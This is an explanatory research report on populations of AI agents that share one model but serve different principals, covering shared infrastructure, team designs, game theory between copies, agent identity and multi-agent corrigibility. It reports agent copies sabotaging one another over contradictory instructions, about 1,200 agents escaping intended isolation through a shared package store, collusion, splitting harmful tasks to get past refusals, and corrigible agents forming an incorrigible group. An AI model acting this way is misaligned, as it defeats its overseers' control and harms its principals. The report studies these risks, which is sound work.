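# Populations of AI agents that share one model but have separate objectives

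## What the agents share and what makes each one separate

An AI agent is a running AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running programs or sending messages. Most agents today rely on a large language model, a program that reads text and predicts what should come next. The model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets during training. Anyone who has the weights can run as many copies of the model as their hardware allows. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers recover the vast cost of training by spreading it over millions of running copies.

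One model works for many people at once. Two of its copies may edit the same files, negotiate a price with each other or wait for the same machine, each following instructions that don't account for the other. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and its objective is what it is trying to achieve. A population is a set of agents that run at the same time and can affect one another. Agents that share a model may differ in little more than their instructions, whereas human rivals also differ in temperament and experience. Tests of a single agent cannot settle how agents treat one another, when they collude, fight or fail to coordinate, or what it takes for people to oversee them.

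### One set of weights, many instances

A model processes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Every token passes through the same weights, which stay fixed throughout. As the model processes the text, it builds up a KV cache, a store of intermediate results that it uses to process the next token. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) calculate that when Llama 3 70B, a model at least 20 times smaller than frontier models, makes its prediction at token 101, it draws on 64,000 separate streams of information (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions), each carrying 128 numbers. Each conversation builds its own cache and ordinarily has no access to another conversation's cache, even when both run on the same weights.

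Hardware is a poor guide to the number of agents. One graphics processor (GPU) can serve many conversations in parallel, and successive steps of a single conversation can run in New York, Texas and California. Beckmann and Butlin follow earlier philosophers in distinguishing the physical instance, a machine that runs the model, from the virtual instance, the model as it takes part in one conversation wherever the computing happens. Virtual instances are the ones to count for questions about coordination. Each virtual instance, or "instance" for short, is one running copy with its own context and history.

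Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, give a definition that makes it easy to see where copies can come apart. An agent has a reasoning policy Φ (in practice the language model), a set of actions it can take with its tools, a memory M, and a decision function π that turns its history so far into its next action. The history h starts with the task and nothing else: h₀ = {s₀}. At each step t the agent picks an action α, the environment E returns an observation o, and the pair joins the history:

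αₜ = π(hₜ),  oₜ = E(αₜ),  hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, αₜ, oₜ)

Agents that run on one model share the same Φ, but their tools, memory and s₀ can differ. Because each action depends on the whole history, a one-line difference in s₀ can grow. Kim and colleagues cite a finding that the agents' pictures of the world overlapped by only 34% after ten interactions.

The easiest way to give a copy its own objective is to write it different instructions. In Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, one agent can start others. According to Anthropic's documentation, each new agent gets a name, a prompt that sets out its job, its own context window (the text the model can take into account) and, if the user wishes, a restricted list of tools. It does not receive the earlier conversation of the agent that started it. Two such agents can therefore have quite different information even when they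 work in the same folder on the same laptop.

Fine-tuning, which means further training on a narrower set of examples, goes deeper. In its plain form it produces a full second copy of the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids this. It freezes each weight matrix W, with d rows and k columns, and learns two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k), whose product acts as a correction to the output h for an input x:

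h = Wx + BAx

With d = k = 8,192 and r = 16, W holds about 67 million numbers and the two thin matrices together hold 262,144, less than 0.5% as many. The thin matrices make up an adapter, which takes up megabytes rather than the gigabytes of a full copy, so an operator can attach thousands of variants to one base model. It is less clear how many operators do this. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, examined 62 systems for running such variants and found that the median main experiment used 20 adapters. Ten of the systems had at least one run with 1,000 or more.

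The agents' objectives are still not wholly separate. In practice, they are separate tasks on top of general aims and manners that developers train into the shared weights. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), for example, sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and the company uses the document in training. Anthropic lists Claude's principals as itself, the operators who build products on the model, and the end users. Anthropic is thus a principal of every Claude instance, while the operators and users, who usually supply the task, vary.

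Those dispositions affect even small details. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that came online together to build a game; 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". The company's researchers argue that agents differ only in their model, context and scaffolding (the software that feeds the model its instructions and tools), so agents that match on all three will act very similarly. They expect more variety outside the laboratory, where agents will have different backgrounds and will not all be Claudes. That seems right for agents with different principals, but less so for a thousand agents that one company launches from a template.

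### The four layers of the substrate

The agents share a substrate with four layers (weights, hardware, workspace and channels). Each layer gives the agents a different way to affect one another or to end up doing the same thing.

Agents that share weights can make the same mistake without communicating. If one copy misreads a confusing error message, other copies that see the message will probably misread it too. Many agents making the same mistake at once is called correlated failure. Similarity may also help, since Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems derived from one base model could find it easier to reason about one another.

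Agents that share hardware compete for it, mostly without any sign of this in their own context. Adapters and KV caches take up the same GPU memory, as Kliukovkin explains, and loading an adapter delays the first word of an answer. Information can also leak through shared caches. Some serving methods save memory by letting different users' requests reuse cached results when their prompts are similar, and *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) cites attacks that extract prompts from such caches.

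The workspace is the set of files, code repositories and services that several agents can use or change. One agent can undo another's work there, or use up something both need, without either sending a message. When researchers at Anthropic gave three copies of a model contradictory instructions about one program on one machine, the copies resorted to sabotage. Claude Code uses a file lock to prevent a much milder problem, two agents claiming the same task.

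Channels of communication (forums, mailboxes, chat) let agents divide work, bargain, warn, deceive and agree on a plan. A channel can be little different from a shared workspace. For example, a mailbox in Claude Code is just a file on disk. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found one another through a shared store of software packages and then exchanged messages. Removing the messaging tools is therefore not enough to keep agents apart, and the operator also has to know what else they can all reach.

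### Four ways to build a population

The simplest arrangement is to run isolated agents in parallel and collect the results. Whoever launches them sets every objective. Anthropic scans open-source software for security flaws this way, pointing each agent at its own piece of code. The drawback is that no agent checks another's work. Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design with equal computing budgets. They found that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 on the way to the final output, compared with 4.4 when a central agent checked the work first.

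That central agent, the orchestrator, splits up a task, hands the pieces to subagents and assembles what they return. Kimi Agent Swarm uses this design, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026). The paper catalogues six recurring team designs and notes that production systems typically combine two or three. A person sets the orchestrator's objective and the orchestrator writes the subagents' objectives, so most objectives in such a population have no human author, although all of them derive from that person's request.

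Agents that work as peers through a shared forum have no leader. Anthropic gave 45 agents a virtual machine each, a forum, and an identical prompt to look for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. All 45 had the same objective, but they divided the work themselves, built tools and came to specialise. Running on Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, while isolated agents found 21 using 6.5 million. This comparison overstates the forum's advantage, because roughly half of the 266 were outside the directories that the isolated agents were told to search. Inside those directories, both methods used about the same number of tokens per vulnerability. Only 12 vulnerabilities were found by both methods, which is a better reason to use the two together than to prefer either.

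Agents in one environment can also work for different principals, each of whom sets an objective. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a small one-week trial marketplace, Claude agents traded on behalf of staff at the company's San Francisco office. Claude first interviewed the 69 participants about what they would sell, what they wanted, their target prices and their preferred negotiating style, according to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports that the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Anthropic could have stopped this market at any time, whereas nobody in an open market could rewrite everyone's instructions.

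By contrast, OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 had far more agents and only one goal. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company divided agents on one internal model into groups whose members could message each other. Some groups got versions of the problem whose solution would prove that the motion stays smooth, and others got versions whose solution would disprove it. When nearly 100 agents solved an easier, related problem in about 50 hours, OpenAI moved agents over from other work and gave them that solution. It also used Codex, its programming agent, to pool the most useful insights from each group. About 88 hours after the start, a group of around 10,000 agents had the answer: under a smooth outside force, a fluid that starts at rest can reach unbounded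 speed in finite time. The agents had sent 2.7 million messages on this problem alone.

OpenAI set every objective in that run and could redirect any group. Even groups working towards opposite answers had no reason to compete, since either answer would have served the same principal. The run is therefore good evidence that thousands of copies can pool their work, but it provides very little evidence about what 10,000 copies would do if each had its own client.

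### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of such groups by what the agents were after and whether anyone wanted them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure between agents whose goals are compatible. For example, driving on either side of the road is safe, provided that everyone chooses the same side. Hammond and colleagues tested a version of this with two fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5, one trained to give way to ambulances by the American convention and the other by the Indian one. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the extra training. Both agents had the same base model and the same aim, but the fine-tuning alone was enough to make them miscoordinate.

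Conflict comes from differing goals. Hammond and colleagues define it broadly as any outcome that could have been better for some agents without being worse for the others. In their example, an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. If every assistant does this, hardly anyone can book. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all lose if they all do so.

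Collusion is cooperation that harms others or that the principals did not want. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017, and in places with two competitors, adoption raised margins by 28%. These algorithms were much simpler than today's agents, and nobody needs to have programmed them to collude, because a system can learn that collusion is profitable.

It is easy to misjudge whether copies of one model share a goal. Agents share a goal only if they pursue the same outcome. If two agents are each trying to win a prize that only one can win, their goals are symmetric but their interests are opposed. Similarly, a thousand copies given the prompt "get my job to the front of the queue" have a thousand different objectives, because each is trying to advance a different job.

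Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors that can bring on these failures:

- information asymmetries: some agents have information that others lack;
- network effects: a small change in the agents or their connections alters the behaviour of the whole group (correlated failure belongs here);
- selection pressures: training and competition favour undesirable behaviour;
- destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops;
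- commitment and trust: agents cannot make believable promises, or use commitments as threats;
- emergent agency: a group acquires abilities or goals that no member has;
- multi-agent security: groups open up new kinds of attack.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* announced this taxonomy in February 2025 and described most of these dynamics as yet to emerge. By August 2026, researchers at Anthropic had produced all three failures in experiments with copies of Claude.

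### How fast the possible meetings multiply

A population of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. The 45 agents in Anthropic's vulnerability search could form 990 pairs. The July incident involved about 27 times as many agents, 1,200, which could form 719,400 pairs, or about 727 times as many. A group of 10,000 could form nearly 50 million. Even if each of the 2.7 million Navier–Stokes messages had gone to a different pair, they would have covered about one in eighteen of those pairs.

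The formula gives the number of pairs of agents that could interact, but how many do depends on how the population is designed. An orchestrator with 44 subagents needs only 44 links, while a single forum post can reach every agent. Because copies have different instructions and histories, a tester who watches one pair can't assume that other pairs will behave the same way.

### What each kind of evidence can show

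Theoretical work, mostly game theory, derives what follows if agents have certain objectives and information. It can prove that a safeguard must fail under stated conditions, or that cooperation between copies is possible, but it can't show how often real agents meet those conditions.

Controlled experiments can identify causes because the experimenter can change the instructions, the model or the number of agents while holding the rest constant. But they tend to be short and artificial, and many use copies of one company's models. Good control also does not guarantee good prediction. Kim and colleagues held prompts, tools and computing budgets equal, but their statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, though it correctly predicted the best team design for 87% of held-out configurations.

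Observers who follow a community for weeks or months can see changes they would miss in a four-hour test, such as habits spreading or rules weakening. But people intervene and operators swap models during that time, and without a comparison group it is hard to tell which change had which effect.

An incident investigation can establish that agents did something nobody had asked of them, but it covers one case and depends on the records and on the company that holds them. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and obtained over a thousand transcripts, which record agents' reasoning, actions and results. They worked partly from reconstructed timestamps and agreed that OpenAI could redact non-public information. Their evidence shows what many of those agents did in one week in July, but it is too limited to estimate how often agents elsewhere do the same.

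Studies of oversight measure how much labour and computing it takes to follow what agents do, and how much known misconduct a monitor catches. They can show that a monitoring method requires too many resources or misses too much for a population of a given size, but they cannot measure how much unanticipated misconduct it misses.

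## Theory: games between copies that want different things

Copies of one model can each predict that the other will think as it does. According to game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, this leads the copies to cooperate in some games, but in others agents that think alike do worse than agents that think differently.

### Playing against a copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, used these payoffs:

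| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| The agent defects | 5 | 1 |

The table shows the agent's payoffs, and the game is the same for the other player. Defecting gives a higher payoff whether the other player cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0), so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. Yet if both players defect, they get only 1 each, while they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

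Now suppose that the other player is a copy. Let p be the chance that the copy chooses as the agent does. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's choice will expect:

cooperate: 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p
defect: 1p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p

Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when 3p > 5 − 4p, or when p is above 5/7 (about 0.71). An agent that is certain of a match expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. An agent that thinks a match is 50% likely expects 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so it defects.

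This is evidential decision theory. Its rival, causal decision theory, counts only what a choice causes. Let q be the chance that the copy cooperates, which the agent can no longer change. Cooperating then earns 3q and defecting earns 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q, so defecting is always better by 1 + q, however alike the two are.

In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) traced both answers to an older puzzle, Newcomb's problem. A person can take or leave $1,000, and also receives $1 million if a predictor foresaw that they would leave it. One good way to predict the person's choice is to put a replica of them in the same position and watch what it does. A fellow prisoner is a replica of sorts, so the prisoner's dilemma amounts to two Newcomb problems side by side. Lewis sided with the causal theory and would have defected even against a partner certain to decide the same way.

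The replica does not have to be a good one for the two theories to disagree. With Lewis's sums of money, the evidential theory recommends cooperation as soon as the prediction is more than 50.05% reliable. Both this figure and 5/7 follow from one formula, in which T is the payoff for defecting alone, R for joint cooperation, P for joint defection and S for cooperating alone:

p > (T − S) / [(T − S) + (R − P)]

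How similar two copies must be therefore depends on what is at stake, and agents with separate objectives may have different stakes. Suppose one copy works for a client who would gain 12 instead of 5 from defecting alone. Its threshold is 12/14, or about 0.86, while the other's is still 0.71. If both agents start by assuming an 80% chance of a match, the first defects and the second cooperates. Their choices then don't match, and once the second agent works this out, it defects too. The difference between their clients would be enough to end the cooperation even if both agents ran on identical weights and reasoned perfectly.

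The payoffs don't show which decision theory is correct. Evidential copies that play one another earn 3 each and causal copies earn 1 each, but a lone causal agent would earn 5 against evidential agents that trust it. In practice, anyone who runs a population of agents needs to know which way the model tends to reason, which depends on its training.

### Superrationality

Hofstadter thought that the argument for defecting was flawed because, if logic determines an answer, all perfect reasoners in the same position must reach it. Two schoolchildren in different counties who divide 507 by 13 will likewise both get 39, though neither influences the other. So each player only has to ask whether everyone cooperating is better than everyone defecting. Hofstadter called such players superrational, meaning that they are rational, count on the others to be rational, count on the others to count on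 this, and so on. Randomising does not improve on cooperating. If both players cooperate with probability c, each has an expected payoff of 1 + 3c − c², which rises until c reaches 1.

Hofstadter tried this with 20 friends for real money, with each making a single choice that counted against all 19 others. Each would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. Fourteen defected and received $43 each, while the six cooperators received $15 each. Two people picked at random from the group had a 56% chance of having made the same choice, well short of 5/7. One friend, Scott Buresh, did assume that the others were going through the same mental process. Buresh had felt inclined to cooperate about a third of the time, so guessed that a third of the group would cooperate, and defected to take advantage of them.

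Copies of a language model should make matching choices more often than 20 friends, and they don't have to be superrational to do it. Lewis noted that partners can also be alike because they are prone to the same sorts of irrationality. But two copies with the same prompt can still act differently, because a model computes a probability for every possible next token and then usually draws one at random. If an agent already knows that its model cooperates 60% of the time in some situation, drawing "cooperate" gives it no evidence about what its copy will draw. Its choice is evidence only to the extent that it is unsure how often the model cooperates.

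Separate objectives are the more serious obstacle. Hofstadter's argument works only if every player sees that they are all in the same position. A buying agent and a selling agent don't even have the same options, so it is unclear what it would mean for one to choose as the other does.

Shared reasoning can also spread doubt. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf invented a game in which 20 people each sit in front of a button. Anyone who presses their button gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but a single press leaves those who held back with nothing. Holding back seems like the obvious choice until a player wonders whether somebody else might waver. A player who has that thought is already wavering, so the others probably are too, which is a reason to waver more. Hofstadter suspected that quick reasoners would be worse at this game than slow ones.

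The danger grows with the number of players. Holding back is the better choice only if there is more than a one in ten chance that all the others hold back too. With 19 others who act independently, a player can tolerate an 11% chance that each of them will press. With 1,199 others, the figure is about 0.2%. A model reliable enough for a team of 20 may therefore be far too unreliable for a population of 1,200.

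### When thinking alike makes things worse

Some games reward players for choosing differently. Suppose 30 agents must each pick one of 30 time slots on a machine, and each slot can serve one agent. If they choose independently at random, each slot stays empty with probability (29/30)³⁰, or about 0.36, so the group fills about 19 slots on average. If all 30 choose the same slot, they fill one. If only 18 choose the same slot, just as 18 of Anthropic's 30 game-building agents chose the same branch name, the group can fill at most 13.

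Agents can't solve this by reasoning alone, because they all reason the same way and would all choose the same slot. Hofstadter explored the problem with an imaginary prize of $1 billion, offered to 20 people who can't communicate. Someone wins it only if exactly one person claims it. Identical players do best if each rolls a 20-sided die and claims the prize only on one particular number. The chance that exactly one of them claims it is then 38%, which gives each player slightly less than a 2% chance of winning.

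The plan works only if players who roll badly then refrain from sending a claim, although they gain nothing by it. Hofstadter imagined a button that rolls the die and acts on the result irrevocably. An operator can easily build this in software by having a program draw the number and send or withhold the claim accordingly, so that the agent cannot reconsider.

Agents that can tell themselves apart do better still. If each agent has a number and agent k takes slot k, all 30 slots fill. Similarity helps here because the agents will probably think of the same simple rule, but each still needs a number and has to know that the others have one too. Real agents that share machines do crowd one another when nobody gives them such a rule.

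Now suppose two copies are working on the same program for different clients, and each wants its own design. An agent gains 3 if its design wins and 1 if the other's does. If they deadlock, both get 0. They deadlock when both insist, and also when both yield, because each then waits for the other to start building.

Let x be the probability that the other agent insists. Insisting works only if the other yields, so it earns 3(1 − x) on average. Yielding works only if the other insists, so it earns x. If one were better than the other, identical agents would all choose it and deadlock every time. The only stable arrangement in which both behave alike is the one where the two are equal:

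3(1 − x) = x, so x = 3/4

Each agent insists three times out of four, so they deadlock in five disputes out of eight, and each has an expected payoff of 0.75. If they settled, even the loser would get 1.

Superrational agents do a little better. They look for the single probability x that is best if both use it, which gives each an expected payoff of 3x(1 − x) + x(1 − x) = 4x(1 − x). This is highest at x = 1/2, where it equals 1, the same payoff an agent gets when both choose the option the other prefers. If they toss one coin that both can see, each gets 3 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 2. Two private coins would not help, since the agents could still choose different options.

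The result of the coin flip needs no enforcement. If it picks the other agent's design and the other agent is going to insist on it, an agent gets 1 by yielding and nothing by insisting. A promise to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma is much weaker, because an agent gains 2 by breaking it.

The agents may still have to bargain over the odds. If the coin favours one agent with probability w, that agent expects 1 + 2w and the other expects 3 − 2w. Whatever the odds, each expects at least 1, compared with 0.75 from fighting, so each can hold out for better odds. Even odds are the natural settlement between two agents in the same position. But an agent could claim that its client has ten times as much at stake and deserves better odds, and the other could not easily check.

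An agent can also try to win by making itself unable to yield, which game theorists call commitment. If it visibly gives up its permission to accept the other design, its copy does best to yield, and the committed agent gets 3. But the copy is likely to think of the same strategy, and if both commit before either sees what the other has done, both get 0.

Clients can cause this without knowing it. Two companies that each tell their agent never to accept a rival design have committed both agents before they meet. Something like this preceded the sabotage among Anthropic's three copies, whose instructions contradicted one another. Bargaining wisely is of limited use to agents whose instructions leave nothing to bargain over, so it would help if operators specified how an agent may settle a dispute as well as what it should aim for.

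### Copies as parts of one self

In all these games, each agent cares only about its own payoff. Suppose instead that an agent values every point its copy earns at v points of its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the copy cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3v and defecting is worth 5. If the copy defects, cooperating is worth 5v and defecting is worth 1 + v. Cooperation is better in both cases when v is above 2/3. An agent that cares this much about its copy will cooperate under either decision theory, without having to predict the copy's choice.

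In the dispute, two agents can fail to coordinate even if each values the other's points as its own. They no longer mind which design wins, but they still have to agree on one. If both yield out of consideration, neither builds anything. Without a coin or a message, two identical agents can still expect at most 1 point each.

The idea that copies might feel such concern predates language models. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered emulations, programs that imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. An owner could save an emulation at its most productive moment, copy it for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Emulations that accepted deletion would be far more productive than ones that minded and resisted it, and where competition had driven wages down to the cost of computing, even a modest advantage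 would let them outbid the rest. Shulman therefore expected competition to favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

That readiness for sacrifice could come from an unusual idea of the self. If psychological similarity is what matters in survival, then deleting a copy and replacing it with one saved last night is no worse than forgetting an evening. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. He recognises that this support is limited, because the survey asked about a person's successor, not about copies that exist side by side. The readiness might also come from loyalty to a cause, as it does in some soldiers. An emulation that cares about all its future copies also has a reason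 to make them care about one another.

Shared values would also have to last. In *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, a talk in Oxford, Shulman (2010) proposed testing a saved version exhaustively, running copies of it for a limited time and replacing them before experience could change their values. Two hostile states might police a treaty this way, using joint teams of copies from both sides that regularly return to a saved state, so that no inspector could carry secrets home. Shulman's argument applied to intelligent software in general.

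The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values help coordination less than Shulman supposed. Even agents with identical values can coordinate badly, as the two considerate agents in the dispute show. Copies that adapt to different jobs will drift apart, and detecting and correcting this may be expensive. An owner can avoid drift by always going back to one saved version, but that version may be worse at every job than a specialist. Property rights, contracts and trade already secure most of the gains from coordination, and a society would need them anyway to protect one family of copies from another. Hanson accepts that workers copied from the same trained emulation would find it somewhat easier to coordinate, but sees no reason for this to extend to a whole civilisation.

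In *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagines a world in which employers train one emulation, or "em", for a job and copy it a million times. All the copies of one original human form a clan. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, most of an em's companions would be slightly different copies of itself or members of other established clans that it works with. Some copies, called spurs, would last only the couple of hours needed to finish a single task. Hanson is both impressed and worried by how well clans would stick together. The chapter *Rules* suggests that clans may form political coalitions even more effectively than families do, so stronger legal safeguards would be needed to keep them from influencing legal decisions.

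Language-model agents already meet some of Shulman's conditions. Every new instance starts from the same saved weights, and many end with their task, much like spurs. But Shulman's method only preserves aims that the copies share at the start. Agents with different clients have different aims from their first token, and replacing them often doesn't change that. They are closer to members of a clan who work for rival firms. Loyalty between copies could then be a problem. If two copies set prices for competing shops, cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma means forming a cartel. The agents' principals, or the shops' customers, might well prefer them to compete.

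### What an instance might identify with

An emulation would inherit a human sense of self, but it is much less obvious what a language-model agent would count as itself. Four candidates lead to different behaviour:

| What the agent counts as itself | Prisoner's dilemma against a copy with a rival task | Someone ends this instance |
|---|---|---|
| Every instance of its weights | Cooperates, because both payoffs are its own | No loss while other copies run |
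| This one instance | Defects, unless it treats its choice as evidence | A loss, if it values continuing |
| Its persona, the character it adopts | Depends on the character's values | No loss if the character appears elsewhere |
| Its task | Defects if that advances the task | No loss if a successor finishes the job |

Philosophers have mostly asked which of these things, if any, has a mind. Their answers matter for the games because they show how much continuity each candidate has. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware. Beckmann and Butlin report three of Chalmers's reasons for rejecting the model itself: it is an abstract object, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves too differently from one context to the next to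 have a coherent character. The last reason applies especially to a population in which copies of one model argue both sides of a dispute.

Another philosopher, Jonathan Birch, doubts that anything in a conversation lasts long enough to count as an individual. He thinks little connects one step of the computation with the next except the written transcript. Beckmann and Butlin answer that the KV cache carries much more than the transcript does. When someone asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before the model wrote the line's first word, and it steered the words that followed. Because such plans are private to the instance, the instance is a good candidate for the self in a game.

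What an agent identifies with also matters if the operator swaps models mid-job. The new model cannot use the old one's cache and must rebuild its own from the transcript, so it might plan a different ending for a line, such as "habit". Chalmers's view allows the same individual to carry on, whereas Beckmann and Butlin think a second mind has probably taken over, but an agent that identified with its task would have no reason to care which view was right.

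Personas complicate this because many instances can share one. Beckmann and Butlin treat a persona as a stable set of dispositions that makes sense as a character, and they propose two further views, that the mind may be a persona within one instance or a persona across the whole model. There is good evidence that models store such characters in an organised way. After researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it gave harmful or hostile answers to half of a set of unrelated questions. Versions fine-tuned on secure code gave none, so the narrow training on insecure code had apparently changed the model's whole character. Two agents on the same base weights could therefore have very different characters if one uses an adapter trained on the wrong examples.

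Instances that share a persona can still have different goals. If two instances of a loyal assistant serve rival clients, their loyalty gives each a reason to side with its own client. They may still share a sense of fair play, such as a willingness to accept a coin toss. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) makes the similar point that two systems can realise the same functional self and still be separate subjects, each with its own interests.

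The view that an agent identifies with all instances of its weights is the worst at explaining how agents with separate objectives behave. If it were generally true, Anthropic's three copies would have had no motive for sabotage. The task view explains the sabotage easily, and so does the instance view if each instance cares about its instructions. But the July 2026 incident included self-sacrifice for peers, which is hard to explain if agents care only about their own instance. Different views may hold for different models or prompts.

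Asking the agents does not settle the matter, because their answers are easy to change. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B, while playing a role, replied that it was a language model but also an engineer. When the researchers shifted its internal activity away from its usual assistant persona, it denied being a language model. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* cites work by Douglas and colleagues showing that how an AI's identity is framed can influence both its behaviour and its reports about itself.

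In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had models play 20 rounds of a public goods game. Each round, every player received 10 points and decided how many to put in a common pot, which was then multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. With two players, a contributor gets back only 0.8 of each point, but both end the round with 16 points if they contribute everything and 10 if they contribute nothing. The researchers told some models only that they were playing another AI agent, and gave others their own model's name as the opponent's.

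In the first two studies this was false, since GPT-4o was playing Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick was playing Qwen3. Telling models they were playing themselves changed contributions by up to 4 points, but not in a consistent direction. In the first study, models instructed to put collective welfare first tended to give less when told this, while models instructed to maximise their own payoff tended to give more. Llama 4 followed no clear pattern. After the experimenters reworded the prompts and stopped repeating the opponent's name each round, the effects shrank, and GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 generally gave less to a supposed copy whatever their instructions.

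Only the third study had real copies play each other, in groups of four. Players now got back only 0.4 of each point they contributed. When told that the others were copies, Sonnet 4 with collective instructions contributed up to about 2.5 points more. With selfish instructions, Qwen3 showed a similar increase, while Llama 4 contributed less. GPT-4o showed no significant change. Seven of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant.

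These results count against any simple rule that models favour themselves. They also don't show why the name matters. A model might care about its copies, or it might expect them to reason as it does, and either could raise its contribution. The four models are old, and all the copies in a game had the same instructions, so the study could not test whether a model would put loyalty to a copy ahead of loyalty to its task. A better test would let an agent choose between partnering with a copy of itself that is working for a rival and partnering with a different company's model that is working on the same job. If it consistently sided with the copy at the expense of its own job, that would be evidence that it identifies with its weights or its persona, and its principal would have good reason to worry.

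## Theory: why safe agents can make an unsafe group

Agents can form a dangerous group even if none of them ever puts loyalty to a copy ahead of its own task. Suppose 30 agents share a machine and each uses at most 5% of its memory. Each agent would pass a test if tested alone, but all 30 running at once could need 150% of the memory and crash the machine. A property composes if a group has it whenever every member does. Staying within a machine's memory does not compose, and neither do many of the properties that make AI systems safe.

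Anderson (2026) argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group of agents can lack a property that all its members have, such as willingness to accept correction, and can have a dangerous capability that none of them has. Someone can also split a harmful task into parts that each look harmless, so a group may complete a task that every member would refuse to do alone. Developers still test agents mostly one at a time. In August 2026, Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, counted only two sets of multi-agent tests in the reports that developers publish with new models: some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5, and a simulated business competition.

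### Corrigible agents in an incorrigible group

An agent is corrigible if it lets the people responsible for it correct it or shut it down. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) proved that two agents that are each corrigible alone can be incorrigible together. They built on the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017 to show why an agent might prefer human oversight.

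In that game, an agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. Acting is worth u to both the agent and the person, and switching off is worth 0. The person knows u, but the agent has only a belief about it. A person who never made mistakes would approve the action when u was positive and stop it when u was negative, so the agent could lose nothing by waiting. Real overseers do make mistakes, and the model assumes that they approve with probability

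π(u) = e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)

A larger β means more mistakes. They are most frequent when u is close to 0, where approval is little better than a coin toss. The agent counts as corrigible if it expects at least as much from waiting as from either alternative:

E[π(u) × u] ≥ max{E[u], 0}

If the agent's belief about u follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this holds exactly when μ lies between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β. An unsure agent waits because the overseer may know better, but an agent confident that the action is good doesn't wait, because it expects the overseer's mistakes to do more harm than the overseer's knowledge would prevent. With σ and β both equal to 1, the agent waits if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

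Agrawal and colleagues then imagine a firm with two advertising campaigns, an agent in charge of each, and one manager who oversees both. Each agent can launch its campaign without asking the manager, wait for the manager's decision or scrap the campaign. If both campaigns run, they split one budget 40/60, so the firm gets 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Both agents want the firm to do well, but each is optimistic about its own campaign (a mean of 0.48) and pessimistic about the other (−0.48). Each cell below gives the payoff that the first agent expects, then the payoff that the second expects.

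| | Second agent launches | Second agent waits | Second agent scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| First agent waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| First agent scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Agrawal and colleagues call an agent individually corrigible if it would wait when all the others switch off. Both agents meet this definition, since 0.49 is more than 0.48. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent would do better by changing only its own choice. A group is corrigible if everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium and if, in every Nash equilibrium, each agent would do at least as well by waiting as by any alternative.

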